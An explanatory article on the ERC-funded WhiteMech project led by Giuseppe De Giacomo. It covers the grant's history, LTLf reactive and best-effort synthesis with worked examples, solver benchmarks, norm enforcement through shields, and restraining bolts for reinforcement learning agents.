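# WhiteMech: Giuseppe De Giacomo's ERC project on white-box self-programming machines

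## The grant and the idea of a machine that programs itself

WhiteMech, short for White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms, was an artificial intelligence research project that the computer scientist Giuseppe De Giacomo ran from 2019 to 2025, first at Sapienza University of Rome and later at the University of Oxford. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of basic research, paid for it. The project studied machines that work out their own behaviour. Such a machine has a formal description of its surroundings and a precise statement of its task. It uses both to compute what to do, and does so again when the surroundings, the task or the rules change. De Giacomo required that people be able to inspect and understand the result.

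De Giacomo works in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that puts facts about the world into logical form so that a program can draw conclusions from them. Much of his research concerns reasoning about actions, where the facts describe what each action requires and changes. In 2013 and 2015 he published two papers with the computer scientist Moshe Vardi that underlie much of WhiteMech. The first dealt with LTLf, a logic for stating tasks that extend over time and come to an end, and the second with computing behaviour from such statements. De Giacomo was a professor at Sapienza when he won the grant. He joined Oxford's computer science department in autumn 2022, according to the department's newsletter, *Inspired Research* (2022). He still lists full professorships at both universities on *about me*, a page for one of his 2025–26 courses.

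### The grant

ERC Advanced Grants go to senior researchers with an established record. De Giacomo applied in the 2018 call (ERC-2018-ADG), and the ERC announced the winners on 28 March 2019. It funded 222 of 2,052 proposals (10.8%), with €540 million in total, according to Science|Business' *UK-based scientists bag 20 per cent of the latest ERC advanced research* (2019). The European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2018 List of Principal Investigators* (2019) lists WhiteMech under PE6, the computer science panel, with Sapienza as the host. The press release in Sapienza University of Rome's *Intelligenza artificiale, materia attiva e precursori sismici* put the grant at about €2.5 million.

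Sources disagree on when the project ended. Opendata, web and dolomites' *White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms*, a copy of older EU records, lists a five-year project, from 1 November 2019 to 31 October 2024, with a budget of €2,499,197. Sapienza University of Rome's project page, *WhiteMech*, also gives October 2024 as the end date. But the last periodic report, CORDIS's *White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms*, covers the twelve months up to 30 April 2025, and the biography in the University of Oxford's *Giuseppe De Giacomo* dates the grant 2019–2025. The project was most likely extended by six months, to April 2025.

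The grant also moved to Oxford, which CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, now lists as the host institution. CORDIS gives no date for the transfer, which presumably followed De Giacomo's arrival there in autumn 2022.

### A broken machine on the line

On the day of the award, the newspaper *La Repubblica* illustrated the project with the example of a factory run by software, in an article that Sapienza University of Rome reprinted with its press release. In the example, when a machine develops a fault, the software isolates it, picks a robot that had been doing a different job, adapts that robot to the missing operation and explains the choice. De Giacomo called this a plan B that the AI draws up on the spot while production continues. He thought the same technology would suit space exploration, or any other field where machines must act on their own.

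Engineers usually prepare for breakdowns by listing the faults that might occur and writing rules for responding to them. This is difficult because there are so many cases. A plant with 20 machines, each either working or broken, has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible states of repair, not counting the half-finished products on the line. One rule can cover many of those states, but somebody still has to foresee every kind of case. In CORDIS's *Developing self-programmable AI devices*, an article on the project's results, De Giacomo calls this "too costly and error-prone" in many application areas. He considers it infeasible where the surprises come from the physical world, or from people who act on circumstances outside the program's design.

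A second answer is to let the software learn its responses, so that nobody has to write them down. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. The factory's software could run through thousands of simulated shifts, with a reward for each finished product. In the CORDIS article, De Giacomo complains that generative AI, another kind of learned system, is a black box. This limits its use wherever a wrong decision could endanger safety or security.

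In *WhiteMech*, an earlier keynote abstract, De Giacomo (2019) complained that rules produced by learning are "hard-wired" too, like those that engineers design. He seems to mean that training fixes how a machine responds, even to situations unlike anything it was trained on. This complaint is less convincing now than the one about black boxes, because a current language model can write a new plan on the spot when given a description of the plant and the fault. But there is no guarantee that the plan will work until someone checks it against an accurate description of what the machines can do.

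WhiteMech's own answer starts from that description, which computer scientists call an environment model: a formal account of which actions are possible and what may follow from each. De Giacomo (2021), in *Reactive Synthesis, Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Linear Temporal Logic*, a set of lecture slides, builds it from the preconditions of each action and its effects, plus a way of settling what the action leaves unchanged. Take a small, invented production line in which a drill puts a hole in each part and a milling machine stands nearby. Part of its model might read:

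- *Drill the part on the drill.* Possible if the drill works. Afterwards the part has its hole.
- *Fit a drill bit to the mill.* Possible if the mill is idle. Afterwards the bit is in place, either straight or crooked.
- *Straighten the bit.* Possible if the bit is crooked. Afterwards it is straight.
- *Drill the part on the mill.* Possible if the bit is straight. Afterwards the part has its hole.

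Fitting the bit has two possible outcomes, and the software does not control which one occurs. In the slides' terms, the agent instructs actions and the environment determines their effects.

If the drill breaks, the first action is no longer possible, and the software searches the remaining ones for another way to make a hole in the part. It cannot predict whether the bit will sit straight, so it needs a strategy rather than a fixed list of actions. A strategy is a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Here the strategy is to fit the bit, straighten it if it is crooked, and then drill. Each run produces a trace, which is the full sequence of situations and actions. This strategy allows two traces, one with the straightening step and one without. Anyone can confirm that both end with a hole in the part by following the two branches through the model.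 WhiteMech sought this sort of guarantee on a far larger scale.

A strategy depends on the whole history because the present situation may not provide enough information. Suppose the plant requires an inspection each time the mill gets a new tool. The mill may then start drilling only if an inspection has taken place since the last tool change, and the machine's current state may not record that.

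All of this depends on the model. CORDIS describes the essence of planning as "program-synthesis under assumptions", where the assumptions are the model of the world. If the model omits the fact that the mill accepts a drill bit, the software will find no substitute for the drill. If bits sometimes snap and the model omits this, the guarantee does not cover a snapped bit. So the machine can cope with events for which nobody prepared a response, but only if its model can describe them. Engineers still have to describe the machines, but this should usually be a shorter job than listing responses, since one entry about the mill serves for every fault in which the mill could help.

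According to the article on the project's results, generative AI could reduce even that work by producing the mathematical model of, say, a room, and WhiteMech's techniques could then compute how to carry out tasks in it. But any mistake in the generated model would carry over into the guarantee.

### What counts as self-programming

The project's last report defines self-programmability as "the ability of a mechanism to adapt to new, unexpected conditions" while still achieving its goals. CORDIS specifies that the mechanism must come up with a new plan or strategy for reaching its goal whenever conditions change. The 2019 keynote abstract gives a wider list of occasions for this, which includes unanticipated circumstances, new goals, new safety conditions, and new regulations and conventions (such rules of conduct are called norms). The machine changes its strategy, but the procedure that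 computes strategies can stay the same, so the machine doesn't have to rewrite its own source code or make itself more intelligent.

A thermostat falls outside the definition because it never produces a new plan. It adapts in the everyday sense, turning the heating on when the room cools, but it follows a single rule at every temperature and keeps sending the boiler the same signal even if the boiler fails.

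A program with a long list of exceptions is harder to classify by watching it, because it responds sensibly to any fault on the list, just as a self-programming machine would. The difference shows at the first fault that is not on the list. The two also differ in where the reasoning happens. With the list, an engineer thought about the plant months ago and wrote the conclusions into the code. De Giacomo insists in the slides that the agent itself, not its designer, has the models of the environment and the task.

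A route planner only just meets the definition. It holds a map, which is a simple environment model, and computes a new route when a road closes. WhiteMech's machines differ in the range of tasks they can accept. Planning in AI typically aims at reaching a desired state, and a route planner's goal is always to be at a given address. The project aimed to handle tasks with an internal order and with conditions that hold throughout, such as going through certain steps, possibly depending on what the machine observes on the way, while always remaining in a safe area. A delivery robot might have to collect a parcel, obtain a signature if the label marks it as valuable, and stay out of the loading bay whenever a lorry is reversing. If its owner then gave it a different task of the same complexity, the robot should manage without a programmer.

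### What "white-box" requires

The grant's summary on CORDIS defines white-box mechanisms as ones whose behaviour people can fully analyse and understand "in human terms" at every moment, with human oversight as a safeguard. The University of Oxford's project page, *White-box Self-Programming Mechanisms*, uses "white-box by design" to mean that people can interrogate, analyse and manage the system at any moment, in terms they understand. Both present this as a response to the risk that comes with self-programming.

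The definition combines several demands, and some can be met without the others. Analysing a strategy means answering questions about it, such as whether the robot arm can ever swing across the walkway while someone is there. A checking program can do this by searching the strategy together with the model. Comprehensibility also requires that a person can follow the answer. The strategy for the small production line meets both demands. An engineer who asks why the mill now has a drill bit can learn that the drill is broken and that the model contains no other machine able to make the hole. A strategy with a million branches could be analysable but not comprehensible. Oversight also requires someone with the authority and time to act on the results of the analysis.

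The same ERC round funded another Italian project on transparency in AI, Fosca Giannotti's XAI, whose full title included "science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making". *La Repubblica* covered the two winners together and described Giannotti's research as being about data. WhiteMech built transparency into the machine itself. The model and the task are explicit before the machine first acts, so an explanation can refer to them.

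### The fields and the applications

De Giacomo planned to combine three fields that had developed largely separately. AI planning contributes methods for finding a course of action from a model and a goal. Formal methods, the part of computer science that proves things about programs, contributes exact languages for specifying tasks and techniques for checking whether a program meets a specification or for constructing one that does. Data management contributes the study of data-aware processes, whose steps read and change the records in a database. The University of Oxford's project page also lists reinforcement learning, so the project did not rule out machine learning.

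Three applications were meant to keep the theory tied to practice. The first is smart manufacturing, also known as Industry 4.0. De Giacomo's slides describe plants that sell manufacturing as a service, where the products are not known in advance and each may differ from the last, so a program written once and for all is of little use. The second is smart spaces, meaning rooms and buildings full of connected devices. The third is business process management, which concerns software that steers work through an organisation, such as an insurance claim from the first phone call to the payment. There, a "breakdown" may be a missing document or a change in the law. The manufacturing work continues in euroFMX, a European project on autonomy in manufacturing. A research job on that project, working under De Giacomo at Oxford, was advertised on SimplyHired.

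## Computing a program from a task

In any of these settings, the task must be stated precisely enough for a machine to compute with it. WhiteMech mostly used linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) for this. LTLf is based on linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates back to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli on reasoning about programs. LTL describes runs that go on forever, which suits software such as operating systems. LTLf has the same syntax but describes runs that end.

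Finite runs are preferred in AI because agents usually handle one task after another rather than devoting their whole lifetime to one, according to *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). A robot, for example, has to finish a delivery and then be ready to reason about the next job. Finite runs also make the computation easier. According to *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026), LTLf solvers scale significantly better than LTL solvers.

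### Stating the task

LTLf starts from facts that are true or false at each step of a trace, such as "the robot delivers the part". The connectives ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not) combine facts about a single step, and temporal operators relate one step to others:

- **X p** (next): there is a next step, and p holds there.
- **F p** (eventually): p holds now or at some later step.
- **G p** (always): p holds now and at every later step until the trace ends.
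- **p U q** (until): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

At the last step of a trace, X p is false whatever p is, because no next step exists. LTLf therefore has a second operator, weak next, which is always true at the last step.

Suppose a robot must deliver a part, but not before the part passes inspection. Let d be true at any step in which the robot delivers the part, and i at any step in which the part passes. The task is then

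F d ∧ (¬d U i)

The first half requires a delivery at some point. The second half requires a pass and forbids delivery before the first one. At each step the robot can inspect the part, deliver it or wait. It controls d directly, but i becomes true only if the robot inspects the part and the part passes.

### From formula to strategy

Software first translates the formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace step by step. This formula needs four states:

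| State | What has happened so far | Where the next step leads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No pass and no delivery | i without d: Passed. d without i: Spoiled. Both: Done. Neither: Start |
| Passed | A pass, but no delivery | d: Done. Otherwise: Passed |
| Done (accepting) | A delivery that respected the rule | Done |
| Spoiled | A delivery before any pass | Spoiled |

A trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton ends in Done. The formula permits a pass and a delivery in the same step, so the automaton has an entry for that case, although this robot cannot inspect and deliver at once.

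With the automaton, the strategy also does not need to store the whole history. The state Passed records that an inspection succeeded, however long ago, so the strategy needs only the current states of the automaton and the model.

The next stage treats the task as a game between the robot and its environment, meaning everything the robot does not control. In each round the robot picks an action and the environment determines the outcome. The robot wins if play reaches Done. The game treats the environment as an opponent free to choose any possible outcome, so a winning strategy works whatever the inspection equipment does. Finding such a strategy from a logical specification is called reactive synthesis.

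To solve the game, the software works backwards from the end, a method that *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) takes from De Giacomo and Vardi's 2015 paper. It begins with the set W<sub>0</sub> of accepting states and enlarges it round by round:

W<sub>k+1</sub> = W<sub>k</sub> ∪ {s : some action in s has all its possible outcomes in W<sub>k</sub>}

When a round adds no new states, the set contains every state from which the agent can force a win. If the initial state is in the set, the agent has a winning strategy.

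Take first a model which guarantees that the part passes by the second attempt at the latest. The game must then keep count of failures, so Start splits into "no failures" and "one failure". The computation runs as follows:

1. Passed joins the set, because delivering leads to Done.
2. "One failure" joins, because the next inspection must succeed and lead to Passed.
3. "No failures" joins, because an inspection leads either to Passed or to "one failure", and both are already in the set.

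The fourth round adds no states because no action leads out of Spoiled. The initial state is in the set, and the strategy consists of the actions that added each state: inspect, inspect again if the part fails, then deliver.

Without the guarantee, inspection may fail forever. Passed joins the set as before. From Start, inspecting may fail and leave the robot at Start, waiting always does, and delivering leads to Spoiled. No action has all its outcomes in the set, so the computation stops with Start outside it. The robot has no winning strategy, because if every inspection fails, nothing it does can complete the task. Standard synthesis reports that the task is unrealisable and returns no strategy.

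### Doing one's best

Returning nothing is a poor response here, because the robot could inspect the part until it passes and then deliver it. That plan fails only if the part never passes, in which case the robot could not have completed the task anyway. In 2021 Benjamin Aminof, De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin published an algorithm for computing such plans, which they called best-effort strategies.

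*Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) defines best-effort strategies by comparing strategies across all the environments that the model allows. An environment is one complete way of responding to the robot, for example failing the first three inspections and passing the fourth. One strategy strictly dominates another if it completes the task in every environment where the other does, and in at least one where the other fails. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

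A robot that waits forever or delivers immediately never succeeds. One that gives up after three failed inspections succeeds only if the part passes within three attempts. One that inspects until the part passes succeeds in all those environments and in many more, so its strategy strictly dominates the other three.

Looking at histories, the possible beginnings of a run, helps show that no strategy strictly dominates this one in turn. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, give each history one of three values. It is winning if the agent can still force success, pending if success now depends on the environment, and losing if success is impossible. They prove that a strategy is best-effort exactly when it achieves the highest available value at every history it can reach. The history is pending after any number of failed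 inspections, and the persistent robot keeps it pending. Once an inspection passes, the history is winning and the robot delivers.

The same result explains why best-effort strategies always exist. The construction starts with any strategy that performs only permitted actions. Wherever that strategy does worse than it could, the construction replaces its instructions from that history onwards with those of a strategy that does as well as possible there. Repeating this leads, in the limit, to a strategy with the best value everywhere.

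If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. A winning strategy succeeds in every environment, so no strategy strictly dominates it, and it strictly dominates any strategy that fails in some environment. An engineer can therefore request a best-effort strategy from the start, and the algorithm will also determine whether that strategy is guaranteed to win.

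To compute one, the software solves the adversarial game described above and a cooperative game over the same states. In the cooperative game, an action qualifies if at least one of its possible outcomes is in the set. The robot follows the adversarial solution where it can force a win, and the cooperative solution where it can't but success is still possible. In all other states, it takes any permitted action.

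"Best effort" is a weaker standard here than in everyday use. The definition covers only whether the robot completes the task, not how quickly or how probably. A robot that waits a month between inspections is also best-effort, because at every point there is still some environment in which it can finish. A factory would probably want a rule against idling as well. In an example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a robot builds an arch out of blocks while a person can move the blocks. The robot has no winning strategy because the person can always dismantle the arch. In their sample run, the person helps for a while, and the robot, seeing this, does nothing for a turn. The person then removes a block, the robot puts it back, and the arch is eventually built.

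### The cost

Best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal and EXPTIME-complete in the size of the planning domain, which is the environment model written as actions and their effects. EXPTIME allows running time to grow roughly like 2<sup>n</sup>, where n is the input size. 2EXPTIME allows growth like 2 to the power of 2<sup>n</sup>, which is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. "Complete" means that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth on the hardest inputs.

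The double exponential comes from translating the goal, since the DFA for a formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's size. The single exponential comes from the model, because a domain with n yes-or-no facts has 2<sup>n</sup> possible states. Solving the game then takes time proportional to its size. Standard LTLf synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete in the goal, so asking for a best effort doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class.

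These are worst cases, and De Giacomo and colleagues describe the double-exponential blow-up as rare in practice. The inspection formula needs only four states. Goals also tend to be short while models tend to be large, so the steeper growth applies to the smaller input. Still, the difference showed when *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* tested the tool BeSyftP, built by De Giacomo and colleagues, on computing strategies for placing objects in a row of locations while a person interferes. BeSyftP handled 1,000 locations with one object, but only ten with six objects. Adding objects lengthens the goal as well as enlarging the model, while adding locations enlarges only the model.

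An older method, which rewrites the whole model as an LTLf formula, handled at most six locations with one object. BeSyftP took only 10–15% longer than a tool that solved just the cooperative game.

### Testing the algorithms

In the symbolic study of 2023, De Giacomo and colleagues compared three ways of organising the computation. All three store states and transitions as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that represent large sets without listing their members. The test was a game in which the agent tries to set every bit of a binary counter to 1. In each round the environment may request an increment, and the agent grants or ignores the request. The model guarantees a run of at least K requests. With up to 10 bits and K up to 10, there were 100 problems, each with a limit of 1,000 seconds on a laptop.

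The first algorithm translated three combined formulas about model and goal into automata. The second translated model and goal once each, then combined the automata and reduced them to the fewest possible states. The third also translated each once, but used a single product of the two automata, without reducing it, for all its games. None of the three solved problems of more than eight bits. At eight bits, the first two ran out of time once K reached 8, while the third solved all ten problems and was orders of magnitude faster.

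These eight-bit problems are a fair test of best-effort synthesis because no winning strategy existed when the counter started from zero. Filling eight bits then takes 255 increments, and the model guaranteed at most ten. The cooperative game took less than 10% of the third algorithm's time, and translating formulas into automata took most of the rest. On some of the problems the third algorithm was faster than standard synthesis, which spends time minimising a larger automaton.

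Solvers have improved since then, mainly by avoiding a complete translation before the game begins. *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (2025), by Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues including De Giacomo and Vardi, presents ltlfsynt, which solves the game while still building the automaton and can stop as soon as it finds the answer. It outperformed existing tools on the team's own benchmarks and ranked first among LTLf synthesisers in the 2025 reactive synthesis competition.

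Many specifications are long lists of requirements joined by "and". Li and colleagues' solver, Cosy, exploits this by handling each requirement separately, discarding the states from which the agent cannot force a win, and then combining what remains. If one requirement is unrealisable, so is the whole list. In the inspection example without the guarantee, ¬d U i is unrealisable by itself, so a solver can stop without checking F d. Cosy solved a notable number of problems that other solvers could not.

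*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) looks for the best result a strategy can ensure when no strategy can guarantee the full specification. Each of its four methods solved between 1,005 and 1,060 of 1,145 unrealisable competition problems (88–93%), with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. On 30 problems, the tool ran out of time while building an automaton. The competition problems cover a much wider range of specifications than the earlier tests on a single family of counters, but the figures do not measure progress since those tests because the problems and time limits differ.

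Most of this work assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which is not true of a robot with a faulty sensor. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) extends ltlfsynt to agents that cannot observe some of the variables. The extension has been available since version 2.15 of Spot, a software library for temporal logic.

WhiteMech's own software is also public. Lydia, by De Giacomo and Marco Favorito, translates LTLf formulas into DFAs by building automata for small parts of the formula and combining them. LydiaSyft couples this translation with a game solver. Favorito and Zhu (2023, *LydiaSyft*) say that it follows the classical order, building the complete automaton before solving the game. According to WhiteMech's project page, *LydiaSyft*, it is open source and can be used as a command-line tool or a C++ library.

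### Goals in tiers

A best-effort strategy pursues one goal, but people often have a minimum they insist on and extras they would like. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025), partly funded by WhiteMech, arranges these requirements and preferences in tiers. Each tier is harder than the one before, in that any trace satisfying it also satisfies all the easier ones.

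Their example is a cleaning robot in a circular building. It can move freely among four offices, but two laboratories lie behind security gates that the building manager may close at any time. The robot starts in Office A with the gates open. Its three tiers are:

1. Clean Office D.
2. Clean both Office D and Lab II.
3. Clean Lab II first and Office D afterwards.

At first, the robot can guarantee only the first tier. If it entered the laboratories first, the manager might lock it in and Office D would stay dirty. So it reaches Office D through the other offices and cleans it. If the gate is then open, the robot can guarantee the second tier too, and it goes on to Lab II to achieve it.

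A best-effort strategy for a single tier might do worse. One for the first tier could stop after Office D, and one for the second could head straight for the laboratory and get stuck. The adaptive strategy guarantees the hardest tier it can at every moment. It also preserves the chance of achieving the hardest further tier that is possible without weakening that guarantee.

This rule always puts a guarantee ahead of a preference. The third tier was the most desirable, but the robot gives it up in its first moves to protect the first tier. An owner who knows that the gates almost never close might prefer to take the chance, but can't express that because the method doesn't use probabilities.

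The computation needs one synthesis for each tier and one for each pair of tiers, or six for three tiers and 55 for ten. The number of syntheses therefore grows only with the square of the number of tiers, though each one can still take time doubly exponential in the length of the formulas. De Giacomo and colleagues call the overhead minor based on this analysis, without having run experiments.

### New goals during execution

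All the methods so far take the complete task as input before the machine starts. A self-programming machine should also accept a new goal during a job. Suppose the part has just passed inspection when the owner tells the robot to recharge before delivering it. If the robot synthesised a strategy for both goals from scratch, it would inspect the part again, because the new computation would not take the earlier pass into account.

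In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, De Giacomo and colleagues require the new strategy to satisfy the old goal over the whole run and the new goal from the present onward. The machine keeps the old goal's automaton in memory and updates its current state during the run. When the recharging goal arrives, the old automaton is in the state Passed. The software builds an automaton only for the new goal, combines it with the old one, and solves the resulting game from that state. Under the new strategy, the robot recharges and then delivers.

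The alternative is to rewrite the old formula so that it expresses what remains to be done, and then translate the new formula from scratch. The two methods give equivalent games, but the rewritten formula can become exponentially longer. The experiments covered 1,230 goals in four families of problems, such as watering plants and driving a car with unreliable tyres, with a one-hour limit for each series of goals. The software added 892 goals using stored automata and 692 using rewriting. With a single plant to look after, it added all 30 goals using stored automata and 19 using rewriting. For goals that both methods could add, the average time per goal was about 9 seconds with stored automata and 155 with rewriting. Neither method could add even the first goal for counters of nine or ten bits, because the initial translation ran out of time.

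A new goal may conflict with the old ones. The method detects the conflict because the combined game then has no winning strategy. It does not choose which goal to drop. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest ranking the goals by priority. Without a ranking, finding the largest compatible set may require trying exponentially many combinations.

They also leave changes in the environment's behaviour to future work. When the drill breaks on the production line, the model changes but the goal stays the same, so the stored automata do not determine what to do. The software has to correct the model and solve a new game.

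## Rules set by others: norms and restraining bolts

In all these methods, the goals come from whoever gives the machine its work. A robot among people must also follow rules from elsewhere, such as a hospital's privacy policy or a law on serving alcohol. Such norms are distinct from the machine's own task. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), an agent keeps its mission while norms limit how it may pursue it. The problem is then to find the policy that best accomplishes the mission among all policies that satisfy the norms. (In reinforcement learning, a strategy is usually called a policy.)

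The inspection formula from the previous section, F d ∧ (¬d U i), combines a task with a norm. F d is the task of delivering the part. The other half, ¬d U i, could come from a regulator, who would weaken it slightly to (¬d U i) ∨ G ¬d, because a robot that never delivers anything doesn't break the rule. A norm also tends to outlast any single task, and its author may know nothing about the robot's software.

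### Three ways to impose a norm

The most direct way to make a machine follow a norm is to add the norm to its task and synthesise a strategy that satisfies both. If the model is accurate, every run of that strategy respects the norm. If no strategy satisfies both, the software reports this before the machine acts. But the model must include everything the norm mentions, such as the guests' ages for a rule about serving alcohol to minors.

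A filter, often called a shield, leaves the choice of action to the machine and blocks any action that could lead to a violation. The machine can be a learned program that nobody understands, and the filter can protect people while the program is still learning. For a norm of the form "never do this", solving a game gives the set of states from which the machine can always avoid a violation, and the filter permits every action that is certain to keep the machine in that set. This doesn't work for a rule such as "report to the nurse eventually", because the machine could stay in the set forever without reporting. Zhu and De Giacomo (2022), in *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications*, proved that a most permissive strategy exists for such goals too, and that computing it takes little more effort than computing a single strategy. *RECREG* (2026) uses shielding in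 reinforcement learning, for safety rules that a finite automaton can check.

The remaining option is to reward the machine for complying and let it learn. This requires very little knowledge of the machine, but it doesn't guarantee compliance.

| Method | Guarantee | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Hard condition in synthesis | Every run respects the norm, if the model is accurate | A model of the machine's actions and of every fact in the norm |
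| Filter | The machine takes no forbidden action, even during training, if the model is accurate | How actions affect the facts in the norm, but not how the machine chooses them |
| Reward | None for any particular run | The rough size of the machine's own rewards, and sensors for the facts in the norm |

### Norms about the past

Many norms permit an action only if something else happened earlier. For example, a hospital robot may send a patient's photograph to a specialist only if the patient has consented. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a passenger who must buy a new ticket before each bus ride. LTLf can express this rule, but its operators refer to the future, so it becomes roughly "no ride before the first ticket, and after each ride, no further ride until another ticket".

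Pure-past temporal logic uses operators that look backward instead:

- **Y p** (yesterday): there is a previous step, and p held there.
- **O p** (once): p holds now or held at some earlier step.
- **H p** (historically): p holds now and held at every earlier step.
- **p S q** (since): q holds now or held at some earlier step, and p has held at every step after that.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the last step. Let s be true when the robot sends the photograph, c when the patient consents and w when the patient withdraws consent. With → for "implies", the rule is

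H (s → (¬w S c))

In words, whenever the robot sent the photograph, the patient had consented and had not withdrawn since.

Software can check this rule without storing the history. Let v record whether ¬w S c holds, starting as false. At each step the software updates it:

v<sub>new</sub> = c ∨ (¬w ∧ v<sub>old</sub>)

A second bit records whether the robot has ever broken the rule. Two bits have four combinations, so a DFA for the rule needs at most four states. In general, a formula with n parts needs about n bits, so its DFA needs at most about 2<sup>n</sup> states.

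An LTLf formula is harder to translate into a DFA than a past formula because its truth may depend on steps that have not happened yet. The usual translation first builds a nondeterministic automaton with branches for the ways the trace might continue, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. It then builds a DFA that tracks all the branches at once, which can be exponentially larger again. Past formulas don't need this branching, so one exponential step is enough.

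The two logics can express the same properties, but the best known translation from one to the other can make a formula triply exponentially larger, so the saving is available only to someone who writes the rule in past form from the start. Swapping each operator for its mirror image can change the rule's meaning. De Giacomo and colleagues show that it turns "the robot is in the room and has obtained a permit" into "the robot is in the room and will obtain a permit later".

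*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) uses the same idea to convert planning for goals about past events into ordinary planning. The planner tracks whether key parts of the formula hold, and the problem grows only polynomially, so existing planners can solve it. The paper also gives pure-past versions of common rules from DECLARE, a language for business processes, such as "b only after a". The experiments used goals such as completing several tasks in a fixed order and did not test norms.

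### The restraining bolt

In *Star Wars*, a restraining bolt is a device that owners attach to a droid to limit its actions. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues built a counterpart for reinforcement learning in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2019). The paper predates the start of the grant and acknowledges other funding, but WhiteMech continued the work, and CORDIS lists restraining bolts among the project's lines of research.

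The designer of the agent and the authority that imposes the bolt each describe the world in their own terms. The agent might observe its position and the objects around it, while the bolt has separate sensors for the facts in its rules. Nobody has to write down how the two descriptions relate. The bolt works as follows:

1. The authority writes each rule in LTLf, or in a more expressive extension called LDLf, and attaches a reward to it.
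2. Software translates each rule into a DFA.
3. At every step, the bolt updates each DFA using the facts from its sensors, and gives the DFA's current state to the agent as an extra observation.
4. When a DFA is in an accepting state, the bolt adds that rule's reward to the agent's own.

The third step is necessary because standard reinforcement learning assumes that a reward depends only on the present situation and the latest action, but a reward for giving each guest exactly one drink depends on the whole history. Two moments can look identical to a robot even though the guest in front of it has a drink in only one of them. The DFA's state records the difference, so the reward again depends only on what the agent can observe now.

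Formally, let S be the set of states the agent distinguishes by itself, and Q<sub>1</sub>, …, Q<sub>m</sub> the sets of DFA states for m rules. The new learning problem has the states Q<sub>1</sub> × … × Q<sub>m</sub> × S. When action a leads from s to s′, the reward is

R<sub>new</sub> = R<sub>agent</sub>(s, a, s′) + the sum of r<sub>i</sub> over all rules i whose DFA is now accepting

The main theorem is that an optimal policy for this ordinary problem is also optimal for the original problem with rules about the past. Standard learning algorithms therefore apply unchanged.

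One condition is that the agent's features and the bolt's facts together evolve with fixed probabilities that depend only on their current values and the agent's action. The agent does not need to know these probabilities. The proof also relies on a stronger condition, which the theorem does not state. Once the agent's features and the DFA states are known, the bolt's current facts must not help to predict the next step. Otherwise, the agent may lack information it needs to act well.

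### One drink and one snack each

The main example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a cocktail party. It observes its own position and the locations of the items and people, and it earns a reward for each delivery. It cannot tell who anyone is or remember who has received what. Without the bolt, it learns only to bring one item to any person by the shortest path. The bolt adds the rule that the robot must serve exactly one drink and one snack to every person, and no alcohol to minors. The bolt uses facts about each person's identity, age and received items.

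The experiment had two guests. Suppose that Ann is an adult and Ben is 15. A DFA for the rule then needs 17 states, 16 for the combinations of who has received what and one for failure. If the robot brings Ann a beer, the DFA moves to a state in which Ann has a drink. A second drink for Ann or any beer for Ben moves it to the failure state. The robot receives only a code for the current state. After many simulated parties, it learns that bringing beer to Ben's seat leads to failure, though it has no concept of age.

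The robot can learn this because each guest sat in a fixed place, so the location identified the person. If Ann and Ben swapped seats at random between parties, neither the robot's features nor the DFA's state would show where the minor was sitting. The robot could still comply by bringing both of them soft drinks, but if a rule required every adult to get a beer, it would have to guess which guest was the adult.

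In simulation, the robot learned to make all four deliveries correctly after about a minute. De Giacomo and colleagues also tested the bolt on three games:

- **Breakout.** The agent had to remove columns of bricks from left to right. One version could shoot at the bricks and trained for 5 minutes. Another could only bounce a ball and trained for an hour on a slightly smaller wall. The same bolt worked for both.
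- **Sapientino.** A robot on a 5 × 7 grid had to visit coloured cells in a set order of colours. A robot that could move in any direction trained for 3 minutes to visit two cells of each of seven colours. One that had to turn before changing direction trained for an hour to visit all three.
- **Minecraft.** The agent from Sapientino learned ten tasks in a simplified version of the game after receiving a different bolt.

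These results show that one bolt can work with different agents and that one agent can learn from different bolts. They are weaker evidence about speed or reliability, because De Giacomo and colleagues chose time limits long enough for the agent to find a compliant policy every time.

### When the bolt fails

An agent can follow the rules only as far as it can learn to, and the paper does not guarantee compliance during or after training. If an authority writes a rule that no policy can satisfy, the bolt, unlike synthesis, will not report the problem.

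Even an optimal policy may break a rule, since it maximises the total reward. Suppose each delivery earns 1 point, and a robot can make 20 deliveries to the nearest guest if it ignores the rule but only four if it complies. The bolt's reward must then exceed 16 points for compliance to give the higher total (leaving aside any discount on later rewards). The experiments avoided this problem by ending each party as soon as the DFA reached failure. At a real party, the authority has to know roughly how large the robot's own rewards are and set the bolt's reward high enough.

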